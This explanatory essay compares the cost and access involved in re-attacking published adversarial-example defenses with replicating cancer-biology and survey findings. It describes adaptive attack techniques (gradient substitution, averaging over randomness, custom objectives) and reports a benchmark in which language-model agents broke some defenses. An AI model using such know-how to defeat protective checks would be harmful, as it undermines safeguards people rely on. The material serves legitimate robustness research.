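# Why broken AI defenses are cheap to expose: the cost and access of re-attacking models compared with replicating experiments

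## Four ways to check a published claim, and the argument from cost

Adversarial machine learning studies how models behave when someone chooses their inputs to make them fail. The best-known example of such an input is the adversarial example, typically a photograph that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person wouldn't notice, but the model misclassifies it. Researchers have spent more than a decade proposing defenses, methods meant to keep a model's answers correct under such attacks. Other researchers have shown that many of these defenses fail, often soon after publication, by running new attacks on the code and trained models that the defenders released.

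Laboratory and survey researchers also check one another's findings, but more slowly and often without the original data. One simple explanation is that attacking a published defense is cheap and the attacker can download most of what it requires. Two competing explanations are that a successful attack may settle a dispute that a failed replication would leave open, and that AI researchers may be rewarded more for attacks than researchers in other fields are for replications.

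### One defense and its break

Every defense comes with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one, a claim of security is either impossible or trivial to falsify. Following a long-standing principle of cryptography, they also hold that the attacker should know everything about how the defense works except some small, replaceable secret, such as freshly drawn random numbers.

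*Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defense for image classifiers by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, shows how this works in practice. The defense gives the classifier several noisy copies of each picture at different resolutions, collects predictions from several inner layers of the network, and combines them with CrossMax, a rule that keeps any single layer's confident vote from deciding the outcome. Under its threat model the attacker may shift each color value of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The measure of success is robust accuracy:

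robust accuracy = the share of test images x that the model classifies correctly for every permitted alteration x′ of x

Researchers can't try every permitted alteration to an image, so they run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. That count is only an upper bound on the model's robustness, because a better attack might fool the model on some of those images too. The usual attack follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels increases the model's error fastest. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, clips the image back inside the permitted range, and repeats, often hundreds of times. In gradient masking, a defense makes the gradient a poor guide for this search, so the attack can fail to find altered images that fool the model even though they still exist.

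Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with its official code on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They first ran AutoAttack, the off-the-shelf attack package the defenders had used, and measured a robust accuracy of 61.8%, in line with the defenders' own repository. Then they replaced the defense's CrossMax step with a plain average, altered pictures to fool this easier model, and tested them on the original defense. Robust accuracy fell to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over many draws of the defense's random noise lowered it to 27.5%, and taking more steps with a different error function lowered it to 11.3%. These figures come from 100 test images, so differences of a few points mean little, but the total drop is about fifty points.

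An attack like this, designed with knowledge of the defense it targets, is called an adaptive attack. It counts as a break only if it stays within the defense's threat model. The first version of the attack by Zhang and his co-authors did not, because a bug let the alterations grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

### The record

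*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of whether language models can break defenses unaided, counts over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Many were broken in batches, in papers that broke eight, nine, ten or thirteen at once. According to Carlini, Rando and colleagues, this is because the research community seldom regards breaking a single defense as a contribution, so attackers look for a failure that many defenses share.

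The batch of eight comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), who themselves claimed seven. Of nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, they circumvented six completely and one partly. The batch of thirteen comes from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020). They chose defenses from the three leading machine learning conferences to illustrate different ideas, and report that they left none out because of the results. Nearly all thirteen defense teams had already tried adaptive attacks on their own work. Twelve teams acknowledged that the new attacks succeeded, and the other never replied.

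These results don't give a failure rate, because attackers choose which defenses to test and thirty is a small part of the literature. The search behind *AutoAdvExBench* found 1,652 papers that may concern such defenses. Some defenses have also held up. Athalye and his co-authors could not refute the claims made for adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their attacks.

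### Reproduction, reanalysis, replication, re-attack

Other sciences have names for their checks, though researchers long used them loosely. In *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), the Center for Open Science settled on three definitions. It calls reanalysis "robustness", which in machine learning means resistance to attack. Adversarial machine learning needs a fourth check, re-attack.

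| Check | What the checker keeps | What the checker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The question, the data and the analysis | Nothing |
| Reanalysis | The question and the data | The analysis, within reason |
| Replication | The question | The data, which are new |
| Re-attack | The defense and its threat model | The attack |

One program, SCORE, provides an example of each of the three older checks. It involved 865 researchers and examined social and behavioral science papers from 2009 to 2018. For reproduction, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, reran original analyses from 143 papers and got precisely the published result for 53.6% of the papers. For reanalysis, Balazs Aczel and 490 co-authors gave each of 100 datasets to at least five analysts, who chose their own methods. According to the Center for Open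 Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 74% of these analyses reached the original conclusion and 2% reached the opposite one. For replication, Andrew Tyner and 291 co-authors, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested 274 claims on new data and found a statistically significant result in the original pattern for 151.

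Re-attacking broke SABRE, a defense accepted at a leading computer security conference in 2024 that filters each picture before classifying it. The original evaluation code replaced the filter's gradient with a rough estimate, a technique meant for filters that have no usable gradient, although SABRE's filter had one. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, changed one line to remove the replacement, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

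Reproduction would have missed this, because rerunning the original code would have repeated the faulty test. Zhang and his co-authors showed the same problem directly when they reproduced the defenders' figure of about 62% and then refuted the claim with an adaptive attack.

Re-attacking a model is more like reanalysis, because the test images stay the same and the procedure changes. But Aczel's analysts each made a defensible choice, and where their answers differed, the reader learned that the finding was uncertain. Two valid attacks on the same model can be ranked, because robust accuracy is a worst-case measure and the attack that fools the model more often gives a tighter upper bound on it.

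Unlike the other checks, replicating a cancer experiment requires a second laboratory to grow its own tumors. The original data are meant as evidence about tumors in general. Errington, Denis and colleagues, in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, describe an attempt to repeat a test of a cancer drug, with and without a tumor-penetrating peptide, in mice with prostate cancer. The original paper gave the strain and sex of the mice and the number of cells implanted, but no detailed protocol for generating the tumors, so the replicating laboratory used its own standard method. If the drug had then performed differently, the tumors could have been the reason. An attacker who downloads a trained model doesn't have this doubt, because the claim is about that model and the copy is identical to the one the defenders tested.

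The contrast between re-attacking a model and replicating an experiment weakens when the defenders release code but no trained model. SABRE's developers answered the first attack with a revised version but could not supply a CIFAR-10 model for it, so Carlini had to train one himself. When he broke it, they replied that the revision was incomplete for CIFAR-10 and that this model needed different adjustments, a reply familiar from failed replications. Later in May 2024 they released further changes with a trained model, and Carlini reduced its robust accuracy to 0% the same day. Zhang's team also had to train its own copies. The larger models behind the defenders' highest figures were never public, so the break challenges those figures only indirectly. A defense paper also usually recommends a method, and any one model is just an instance of it. Tramèr and his co-authors refute the evaluations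 but allow that some version of a technique might still help.

### The argument from cost

The explanation from cost and access runs as follows.

1. Re-attacking a published defense is cheap and fast.
2. It is cheap and fast because defenders make their code and weights public.
3. Checks in other fields are costly, or rest on partial data.
4. Fields check more, and more combatively, where checking is cheap.

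Therefore cost and access explain much of the culture of breaking.

Carlini's same-day break of a SABRE release shows how fast an attack can be. It is less clear how much public code helps. Tramèr's team could get source code for all thirteen defenses it targeted, either publicly or on request. Two years earlier, only three of the seven defenses that Athalye's team circumvented had complete public code, so the attackers wrote their own implementations. Released code can also be hard to run. When the *AutoAdvExBench* team tried to run released defenses, the vast majority did not work after a few hours' effort, mostly because of outdated software libraries and missing instructions. Access to code makes attacks take less work, but skilled attackers have managed with less access than the argument assumes.

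Of the 600 papers that Miske's team sampled, 144, or 24%, had data available, and only about a fifth of the papers had both data and code.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that people check more when checking is cheap, and the evidence for that claim is thin. The statistician Andrew Gelman made a related argument in Slate's *Why Does the Replication Crisis Seem Worse in Psychology?* (2016). He argued that psychology's troubles are so visible partly because the field is open, and outsiders can get its data, or at least find its mistakes, relatively easily. But he also listed four other factors: psychology's long debate about measurement, overconfidence in clean experimental designs, the prominence of the researchers involved, and the public's liking for the subject. Data sharing also doesn't closely match the amount of public criticism. Miske and colleagues obtained data for about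 54% of papers in political science and 39% in economics, against 14.5% across business, education, psychology and sociology together. If low cost explains psychology's case, the low cost of running a new survey may matter more than that of obtaining an old dataset.

An inequality helps to keep the explanations apart. It is this text's own simplification and comes from none of the works above. An outsider attempts a check when

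q × d × R > a + r

where q is the chance of finding a failure, d the chance that others accept the failure as settling the matter, R the reward if they do, a the cost of access and r the cost of running the test. R, a and r need a common unit, such as weeks of work.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose R is worth ten weeks in every field. For a released defense, let q be 0.8, d be 0.9 and the total effort be two weeks. The expected return is 7.2 weeks, so the attack is worth making. For a laboratory finding, let q be 0.5, d be 0.3 and the total effort be forty weeks. The expected return is only 1.5 weeks, so nobody would volunteer to replicate it. Even if the replication took two weeks, the return would still fall short, so on these numbers low effort alone would not make checking a habit. But if attacking the defense took eight weeks, people would stop doing that too, because the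 effort would exceed the return.

The argument from cost concerns a and r. Other explanations are that breaks persuade people more (d), defenses fail more often (q), or attackers gain more by showing a failure (R). The figures above give a rough idea of q. Slightly under half of the SCORE replications failed, while all thirteen defenses in Tramèr's selection failed when re-attacked. The defenses therefore failed about twice as often, but the two samples were selected differently.

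The inequality describes volunteers who cover their own costs, so it doesn't apply to SCORE, which the US defense research agency DARPA funded. The inequality also doesn't account for tone. Tramèr's team wrote to every group of authors before submitting its paper and offered to share its code, while Carlini prompted GPT-4 with a published checklist to point out SABRE's errors and printed the answers. Both worked with code that the defenders had supplied, so access can't explain the difference in tone.

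The terms are not independent either. More work on an attack raises the chance that it succeeds, so q depends partly on r. Access also affects d. Carlini's break of a SABRE model could be disputed when he had trained the model himself, but that objection no longer applied once he attacked the released model.

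## What it takes to attack a released defense

The computing time needed to re-attack a published defense usually costs a few dollars, but skilled labor costs far more. Public code saves that labor only if it still runs, so releasing code and weights doesn't guarantee that a re-attack will be cheap or fast.

### From download to break

An attacker first needs the defense's code and, ideally, its trained weights. If either is missing, the attacker asks the defenders for it or rebuilds the defense from the paper. Next, the attacker gets the defended model to classify a single picture. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al.) recommends that defenders supply a one-line script for this, because they often care more about running their whole evaluation efficiently. The attacker then reruns the defenders' test. If the result matches the published figure, the copy is probably faithful,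 and the defenders can't easily blame a later break on a faulty copy.

Thermometer encoding was one of the ICLR 2018 defenses that Athalye and colleagues attacked. It replaces each color value, normally a number between 0 and 1, with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the color value usually leaves the row unchanged but occasionally flips a digit. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use it to work out how to change the image. The defenders designed an attack for the encoded images, also used it for adversarial training, and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

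Athalye and his co-authors reproduced the 80%. The defenders' own results already gave a reason to doubt it. Adversarial examples made on a different model, without any access to the defense, had lowered its accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access could simply use those same pictures, so an attack with full access that does worse must be missing something. The attackers replaced the encoding's sudden jumps with a ramp:

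ramp for level k of l = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

where x is the color value. They kept the real encoding when computing the model's answer and used the ramp only to compute the gradient. (SABRE's developers misapplied the same technique to a filter that didn't need it.) Robust accuracy fell to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training kept without the encoding.

Athalye's team lists other signs that an attack has failed even though the model is still vulnerable. A single large step may work better than many small ones, or random guessing may find adversarial examples that the gradient search missed. An attack may also fail on some pictures even when it can change them without limit.

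Tramèr and colleagues also doubted the reported accuracy of a defense built on error-correcting codes. It trains several networks to answer different yes-or-no questions about a picture, then combines the answers to choose a class. The defenders reported nearly 40% accuracy even when the attacker could shift every color value by half its full range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture into the same uniform gray, so no classifier of ten classes should do better than about 10%. In the code, Tramèr's team found a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradient numerically unstable. They removed part of the chain and changed the error function, which brought accuracy below 20% when each color value could change by at most 8 steps out of 255, the usual limit. Then they pushed each picture toward each of the nine wrong classes, from five random starting points,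 and accuracy fell below 5%, compared with the 57% the defenders had reported.

An attacker's first idea often fails as well. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked a detector that runs a network many times while randomly switching off some of its units, and rejects any picture on which the answers vary too much. They searched for an altered picture x′ that minimized

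‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The left-hand term measures how far x′ is from the original picture x. The penalty ℓ is high while the attack is failing, and c sets its weight. If c is too small, the search barely changes the picture and the model still gets it right, but if c is too large, the search changes the picture too much.

Carlini and Wagner's first penalty included the detector's own measure of variation, but the detector still caught 60% of the altered pictures. The measure is computed from the network's probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c, the penalty's weight, worked. They then froze several random versions of the network and added up the penalty for each, which fooled the defense 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times as large as without the defense, though people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner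 considered this defense the only one of their ten targets they had not completely broken.

The last step is to publish the attack. Carlini and Wagner put theirs on a web page, *Breaking Neural Network Detection Schemes*, under a license that lets others reuse it. Athalye's team released its attacks along with its own versions of the defenses. Defenders can then check the attacks for mistakes, and they should, because attacks can contain bugs like the one Stanislav Fort found in the first attack on his defense.

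### What the computing costs

Suppose a rented graphics processor costs $2 an hour and can compute a network's gradients for 5,000 small images a second. An attack that takes 1,000 steps on each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images needs 10 million of these gradients. At the assumed speed, that takes about 33 minutes and costs about $1.

Athalye's team used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how long the search took to settle. The attack on error-correcting codes used nine target classes, five starting points and 100 steps for each combination. One of Tramèr's attacks was far more expensive. The defense, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the gradient at any point is valid only for extremely small changes. The attackers got around this by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random variations of the picture at every one of 100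 steps. At the same assumed speed and price, these attacks would cost:

| Attack | Passes per picture | Time for 10,000 pictures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 33 minutes | $1 |
| 9 targets × 5 starts × 100 steps | 4,500 | 2.5 hours | $5 |
| 10,000 steps | 10,000 | 5.6 hours | $11 |
| 100 steps × 20,000 variations | 2,000,000 | 46 days | $2,200 |

Ensembles and larger networks would cost more to attack, because each pass takes longer. But an attacker can lower the cost by testing fewer pictures. On 100 pictures, the most expensive attack in the table would take about 11 hours and cost $22.

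Defenders have sometimes overestimated how much computation an attack needs. One ICLR 2018 defense randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. The paper proposing it dismissed an attack that covered many of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws and reduced the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. They also argue that a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes a second.

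At an assumed $100 an hour, an expert's eight-hour day costs $800, more than 700 times as much as the 1,000-step attack. Much of that time goes into ideas that don't work. Tramèr and colleagues describe their false starts against a defense that combined three networks, four scoring terms, a lot of randomness and a detector. Using more steps didn't help. Random noise worked surprisingly well, which led them to discover that the model sometimes misclassified even unaltered pictures if they submitted them repeatedly. They then found that only one of the four scoring terms mattered. Attacking that term brought accuracy below 5%, but the detector still caught 10% to 20% of the altered pictures. Attacking the detector's score directly was slow and failed. A more complicated attack reached a 99% success rate on CIFAR-10, and only afterward did they notice a simpler one they had overlooked, which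 reached 100%.

### Getting a copy that works

Public code saves an attacker the work of rebuilding the defense. When Athalye's team attacked the ICLR 2018 defenses, it spent five times as long re-implementing them as attacking them, according to a footnote in Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide. At that ratio, working code would reduce a six-week project to one week. This is the best evidence that public code makes attacks faster, though it comes from a single project by unusually skilled attackers.

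The same project shows that attackers will sometimes do the extra work. Carlini and Wagner did too, rebuilding seven of their ten targets because they could not get the code even after contacting the authors. Defenders seem to have become much more willing to share code since then, though the samples differ. Four of the nine defenses in Athalye's study had complete public code, and Tramèr and colleagues obtained code for all of theirs.

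If a defense is released as code without weights, an attacker has to train the model first, which can take a lot of work. Carlini and Wagner found one detector very hard to train, and tried different optimizers, settings and starting weights. Their best version caught 81% of the adversarial examples from a strong attack, but also rejected 28% of ordinary pictures. They could rule out the simplest explanation, that their copy was broken, because it caught 99% of adversarial examples from weaker attacks, as the detector's designers had claimed. Without a check like that, an outsider can't tell whether a poor result comes from the defense or from the training. This is one reason Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to release the exact model behind their published figures.

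Even public code often fails to run. To build *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues used software to narrow more than 600,000 preprints down to 1,652 candidates. They dropped papers without a link to public code, then went through the rest by hand to pick defenses that differed from one another. That left 211 papers, and they got the code for 46 of them (22%) to run. The drop from 211 to 46 is a fair measure of how much public code an outsider can use after a few hours' work. The 211 doesn't show how many defense papers come with code, because the 1,652 included false positives and the team deliberately left out near-duplicates.

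Most of the failures came from the software setup, and the team stressed that a failure to run doesn't make a paper wrong. If each attempt took three hours, the team would have spent nearly 14 hours on setup for every defense that worked. An attacker interested in one defense can keep trying for longer or ask for help. Carlini and his co-authors thank many defenders for helping them implement the defenses correctly, so access can depend on the defenders' cooperation as well as their files.

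### Attack packages and leaderboards

Ready-made attacks save researchers some of the work of writing their own. Researchers have shared libraries of attacks for years, including CleverHans and Foolbox. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, runs several attacks without the user having to tune their settings. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and others introduced that year, ranks defenses by their robust accuracy, mainly under AutoAttack, and offers many of the models for download. An outsider can skip most of the early steps of a re-attack on those models.

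A package like AutoAttack is most useful against defenses whose authors tested them too weakly. In one of Tramèr's thirteen cases, the defenders ran three nearly identical attacks for ten steps each, which the attackers thought too few for the search to finish. Some attacks need only the model's answers, not its gradient, and Carlini and colleagues note in *AutoAdvExBench* that these alone can break many defenses.

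Packages do worse when a defense needs a new objective. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that researchers had tuned all existing attacks against existing defenses, so the default settings may well fail against a new one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defense, for example, held up far better under AutoAttack than under an attack designed for it. Defenders can also run the package before they publish, so published defenses will tend to be the ones it can't break. Some of those will be robust, but others will have flaws the package doesn't test for. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen of their targets, and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

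### AI agents as attackers

Carlini and colleagues tested that conclusion with agents, language models that can run code, read the output and try again. Each agent received a defense's code and 1,000 pictures to alter. It succeeded if the altered pictures cut the model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the originals. The team used 51 real implementations from the 46 papers and 24 teaching versions from a self-study course, whose creators had rewritten published defenses to make them easy to analyze.

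An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded against 18 of the 24 teaching versions, or 75%. The paper gives its success rate against real code as 13% in one place and 17% in another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on real code, with 11 of 51 (about 21%), but succeeded against only 13 of the 24 teaching versions. Both agents did far better on the teaching versions, which have cleaner code, and this suggests that messy code was a large part of the difficulty.

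The agents worked in stages that follow the steps a person would take, so the team could see where they got stuck. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the numbers were:

| Stage | Implementations completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on a picture in a standard format | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Take one useful step along the gradient | 13 |
| Carry out an attack of many steps | 11 |

The team warns that judging the intermediate stages is partly subjective. Still, 20 of the 40 failures came at the first stage, even though people had already installed the software and made the defense run. No agent succeeded against any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Giving an agent the published attack on its target barely improved the success rate.

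The agents did well against some defenses that human attackers had already broken and badly against others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut the accuracy of the original SABRE from 99.8% to 3.1%. Against Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defense, the best agent only cut accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%, a much smaller drop than AutoAttack achieved in the human re-attack.

An agent's success also doesn't always mean that the defense is broken, so a person still has to check each one. For each type of picture, the benchmark tests every defense under the same standard limits on how much an attack can change the picture, and these may differ from the limits in a defense's own threat model. The team may also have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings for them, and says that its results shouldn't count as conclusive evidence against any particular method.

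But the attempts were cheap, costing between $0.51 per defense for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 for OpenAI's o1. Even if only one attempt in eight succeeds, each success costs about $4 at the lower price. Someone could therefore try an agent on every released defense that runs and have experts examine only the promising results. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, which date from early 2025 or before, so current agents would probably succeed more often. Tramèr's conclusion still holds for fixed attack packages, but agents could already automate some adaptive attacks in 2025.

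### Who gets attacked

Defenders have a lot of control over how hard their work is to attack. Releasing code, weights and a working script saves an outsider most of the labor, which makes it more likely that someone will find a flaw. If attackers choose the easiest targets, the most careful defenders will therefore see their work broken most often. When defenders release nothing, their work is harder to check, and they can dispute any break of a rebuilt copy.

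Available code influenced the choice of targets in the main attack papers less than one might expect. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers that proposed detectors, whether or not they came with code. Athalye and colleagues took all the ICLR 2018 defenses that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge, except those that offered a mathematical proof. Neither team chose targets based on code, and both rebuilt what they couldn't get. That was possible when the field was small, but nobody can rebuild hundreds of defenses, especially when breaking just one seldom counts as a contribution. Available code therefore probably matters more now. *AutoAdvExBench* excluded defenses without public code from the start, and so will anyone who uses agents in the same way.

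Testing mainly the defenses with public code would distort the record of which defenses fail. Suppose that half of all defenses are flawed, with or without public code, and that every test of a flawed defense exposes the flaw. If attackers test 80% of the defenses with public code and 10% of the others, they would break 40% of the first group and 5% of the second. Defenses with public code would then appear to fail eight times as often. Yet an unbroken defense would deserve more trust if its code were public, because 83% of the unbroken defenses with public code would be sound, compared with 53% of those without.

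## What it costs to replicate a laboratory or survey finding

Replicating a set of experiments from one cancer biology paper takes years and costs tens of thousands of dollars. Repeating a survey or a simple behavioral experiment can cost much less. The argument from cost depends on checks outside machine learning being expensive, which is true of laboratory work but much less true of surveys.

### The cancer biology project

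The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology ran from 2013 to 2020. Errington and colleagues chose 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012, most of them in journals of the *Nature* and *Cell* families, and picked 193 experiments that supported the papers' main conclusions. For each paper they wrote a protocol and an analysis plan, and the journal *eLife* arranged reviews of both before any experiment began. In this format, called a Registered Report, the journal commits to publishing the results regardless of the outcome. Commercial laboratories and university facilities then did the work for a fee.

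| Stage | Experiments remaining |
|---|---|
| Chosen for replication | 193 |
| Still planned after contact with the original authors | 110 |
| In a protocol submitted to *eLife* | 97 |
| In an accepted protocol | 87 |
| Started | 76 |
| Completed | 50 |

The 50 completed experiments came from 23 of the 53 papers. Most of the uncompleted experiments ended before any laboratory work, when the team dropped 83 after writing to the original authors. Sometimes the authors wouldn't share a material, or the cost estimate rose too far. The team also gave up some feasible experiments to save money for others that were further along.

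### Missing methods and materials

None of the papers described an experiment fully enough for the team to write a protocol without asking questions. For 17 of the 193 experiments, the papers left out only small details, such as a catalog number or the density at which to grow the cells. For the ten least completely described, they also left out details such as how many cells to inject into each mouse or which days to measure the tumors.

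The team needed the original numbers too, because the size of an effect determines how many animals a replication should use. Only four experiments had any data openly available. After asking the authors, the team got raw data for 31 more and summary figures for 27, but nothing for the other 131 (68%). Where it had only a graph, the team estimated averages from the heights of the bars.

The original authors were extremely helpful for 26% of the experiments, and some tracked down former colleagues who had moved to other institutions. For 32%, they gave no useful help or never answered, and a few questioned the value of replication and declined to take part. The amount of help the team requested explains little of this difference, because it correlated only weakly with how much the authors helped (−0.20).

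For 136 experiments (70%), the team had to ask for key reagents, such as cell lines, antibodies or engineered mice, that it could not buy or order from a repository. Authors offered to share them for 94 of the 136.

Researchers who agreed to share materials could not always deliver them. One replication needed a particular plasmid, a small ring of DNA used to carry a gene into cells. The original authors agreed to share theirs, but research institutions usually first require a material transfer agreement, a contract that sets out what the recipient may do with the material. The agreement was still not final more than a year later, so the replicators remade the plasmid at extra cost and deposited it in a public repository. A defender who agrees to share a trained model can usually just upload it.

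### Experiments that didn't work as described

Experiments often needed changes even when the laboratories had a complete protocol and the right materials. Of the 76 experiments they started, only 25 followed the reviewed protocol unchanged. The other 51 needed modifications, which the team carried out completely for 21.

In one experiment, the team planned to give mice a cancer drug once their tumors reached a certain stage. The tumor cells carried a gene that makes them glow, so the team could use the amount of light to decide when to start. The mice became ill, so the cancer was growing, but the scanner detected no light. The team selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to work out new timings, and eventually completed the experiment.

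Another replication set out to test a claim that brain tumors produce some of their own blood vessel cells, and that killing those cells shrinks the tumor. The protocol required at least 80% of the cancer cells to express an inserted gene before they went into mice. The laboratory tried new cells, new plasmids and changes that the original authors suggested, but never reached 80%. Costs were growing and the team had not found a solution, so it stopped before the mouse experiment and the original claim remained untested.

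### Time and money

On average, a replication took 197 weeks, or nearly four years:

| Phase | Mean length in weeks |
|---|---|
| Designing the experiments and writing the protocol | 30 |
| Peer review of the protocol | 19 |
| Preparing the experiments | 12 |
| Running the experiments | 90 |
| Analyzing the data and writing the paper | 24 |
| Peer review of the results | 22 |

These are calendar weeks rather than weeks of full-time work, and fewer papers reached the later phases, so the table gives only a rough idea of how much time better access would save. A volunteer could skip both rounds of peer review, which took 41 weeks. Even if the original papers had also come with complete protocols and every material had been in a repository, so that design and preparation took no time, running the experiments and analyzing the results would still have taken 114 weeks, more than two years. Better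 access might have shortened that somewhat, since missing materials caused some of the delays, but it would not have changed how long mice and tumors take to grow.

Access matters more to attackers than to scientists replicating experiments. Working code would have saved Athalye's team about five-sixths of its work on the ICLR 2018 defenses. In the cancer project, design and preparation, the stage that better access would shorten, took only about a quarter of the time not spent in peer review. Laboratory replications would therefore still be slow even if laboratories were as open as machine learning.

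Errington and colleagues first budgeted $25,000 per paper. Their estimate rose to $35,750 when peer review of the protocols began and to $42,017 when the laboratories started collecting data, and the final cost averaged $52,574. The cost appendix to the project's report shows that this last figure is per paper, although the report at one point gives roughly the same sum as the cost per experiment. The team spent $1,524,640 on the 29 papers with accepted protocols, or about $30,500 for each of the 50 completed experiments. Neither average includes the salaries of the staff who ran the project or the reagents that suppliers donated.

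Grens reported in *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks* that the organizers cut the project from 50 papers to 37 because the cost per paper had risen to nearly $40,000. Replications of the 13 dropped papers had made little progress and included expensive animal experiments.

### How many people a survey needs

A survey or behavioral experiment requires human participants. In a simple experiment, researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups, treat the groups differently, and compare their average answers. The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. Power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power with a two-tailed threshold of p < .05, as the cancer team did.

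With n people in each group, chance makes the measured difference vary around the true one, with a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. The result is significant if the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of people needed in each group:

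n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

If d is 0.5, the study needs about 126 people, split evenly between two groups. If the true effect is half as large, it needs about 502, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample. Replicators often face this problem, since published effects tend to be too large. If they trusted the published 0.5 and recruited 126 people, they would detect the smaller effect only about 29% of the time.

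Recruiting more people for an online survey is cheap. At an assumed $3 per person, 126 people cost $378 and 502 cost about $1,500. If a researcher spends two weeks on the study, labor adds $8,000 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier for an expert attacker. This makes labor the main expense, as it is when attacking a defense.

Laboratories can't easily enlarge their samples. According to eLife's *Effort to repeat key cancer biology experiments reveals challenges and opportunities*, the replicated effects were 85% smaller on average than the original positive ones. The replication team planned its animal experiments to detect effects of the original size, with an average of 30 animals each. Detecting an effect 85% smaller with the same power would take about 44 times as many animals, or more than 1,300 per experiment.

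### What SCORE found and what it cost

In SCORE's replications, which covered 164 papers, the median sample was 545 people or other units, compared with 206 in the original studies, according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. In a comparison of two equal groups, these correlations correspond to a d of about 0.52 and 0.20, and detecting them would require about 59 and 389 people per group. So even a replication with 545 people would detect the smaller effect only about two times in three.

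The proportion of papers that replicated depends on the definition of success. The SCORE researchers applied 13 criteria and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. The highest rate came from pooling the original and replication data and testing the combined effect, which is generous because the original positive result counts toward success. The lowest came from requiring the original effect to fall within the replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the new data. By that criterion, a replication that finds a much larger effect also counts as a failure.

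*Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) tested criteria for replication success at typical sample sizes and found that a single replication often can't establish whether a finding holds. A firm answer may therefore cost several times as much as one replication.

The cost of each SCORE replication is harder to estimate. The Center for Open Science announced in *Can machines determine the credibility of research claims?* (2019) that its agreement with DARPA could be worth more than $7.6 million over three years. Dividing $7.6 million by SCORE's 296 replications, some of which tested the same claim, gives about $26,000 each. The true figure could be lower, because the agreement also paid for a database of some 30,000 claims and for coordinating other kinds of checks, or higher, because the estimate leaves out a second DARPA agreement and any unpaid work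 by researchers. At least some replicators were paid, according to *SCORE Replications Final Call* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2022), a participant's post recruiting people to replicate findings with existing data.

When a suitable dataset already exists, replicators can use it to save the cost of recruiting participants. SCORE's replicators did this for 66 of the 164 papers, testing the claim on data that the original study had not used. About 51% of these papers replicated by the usual test of statistical significance, similar to the 48% rate for papers tested on newly collected data.

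The SCORE papers that researchers chose to replicate also give some evidence on whether people check more findings when checking takes less time and money. The program randomly selected 1,500 papers as eligible, but research teams started replicating only 198, mainly because of limits on time and money. They started on 18% of the eligible papers in psychology and 16% in business, where replicators mostly collected new data, but only about 8% in political science and education. Access to old data can't explain this pattern, because political scientists had been the most likely to make their original data available.

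The low cost of collecting new data in psychology might explain the difference between fields, but sociology doesn't fit that explanation well. Replicators began work on 14% of sociology papers and mostly used existing data. Teams also needed the right expertise and an interest in the subject, and psychologists had already organized several large replication projects. These numbers are therefore only weak evidence that low cost encourages checking.

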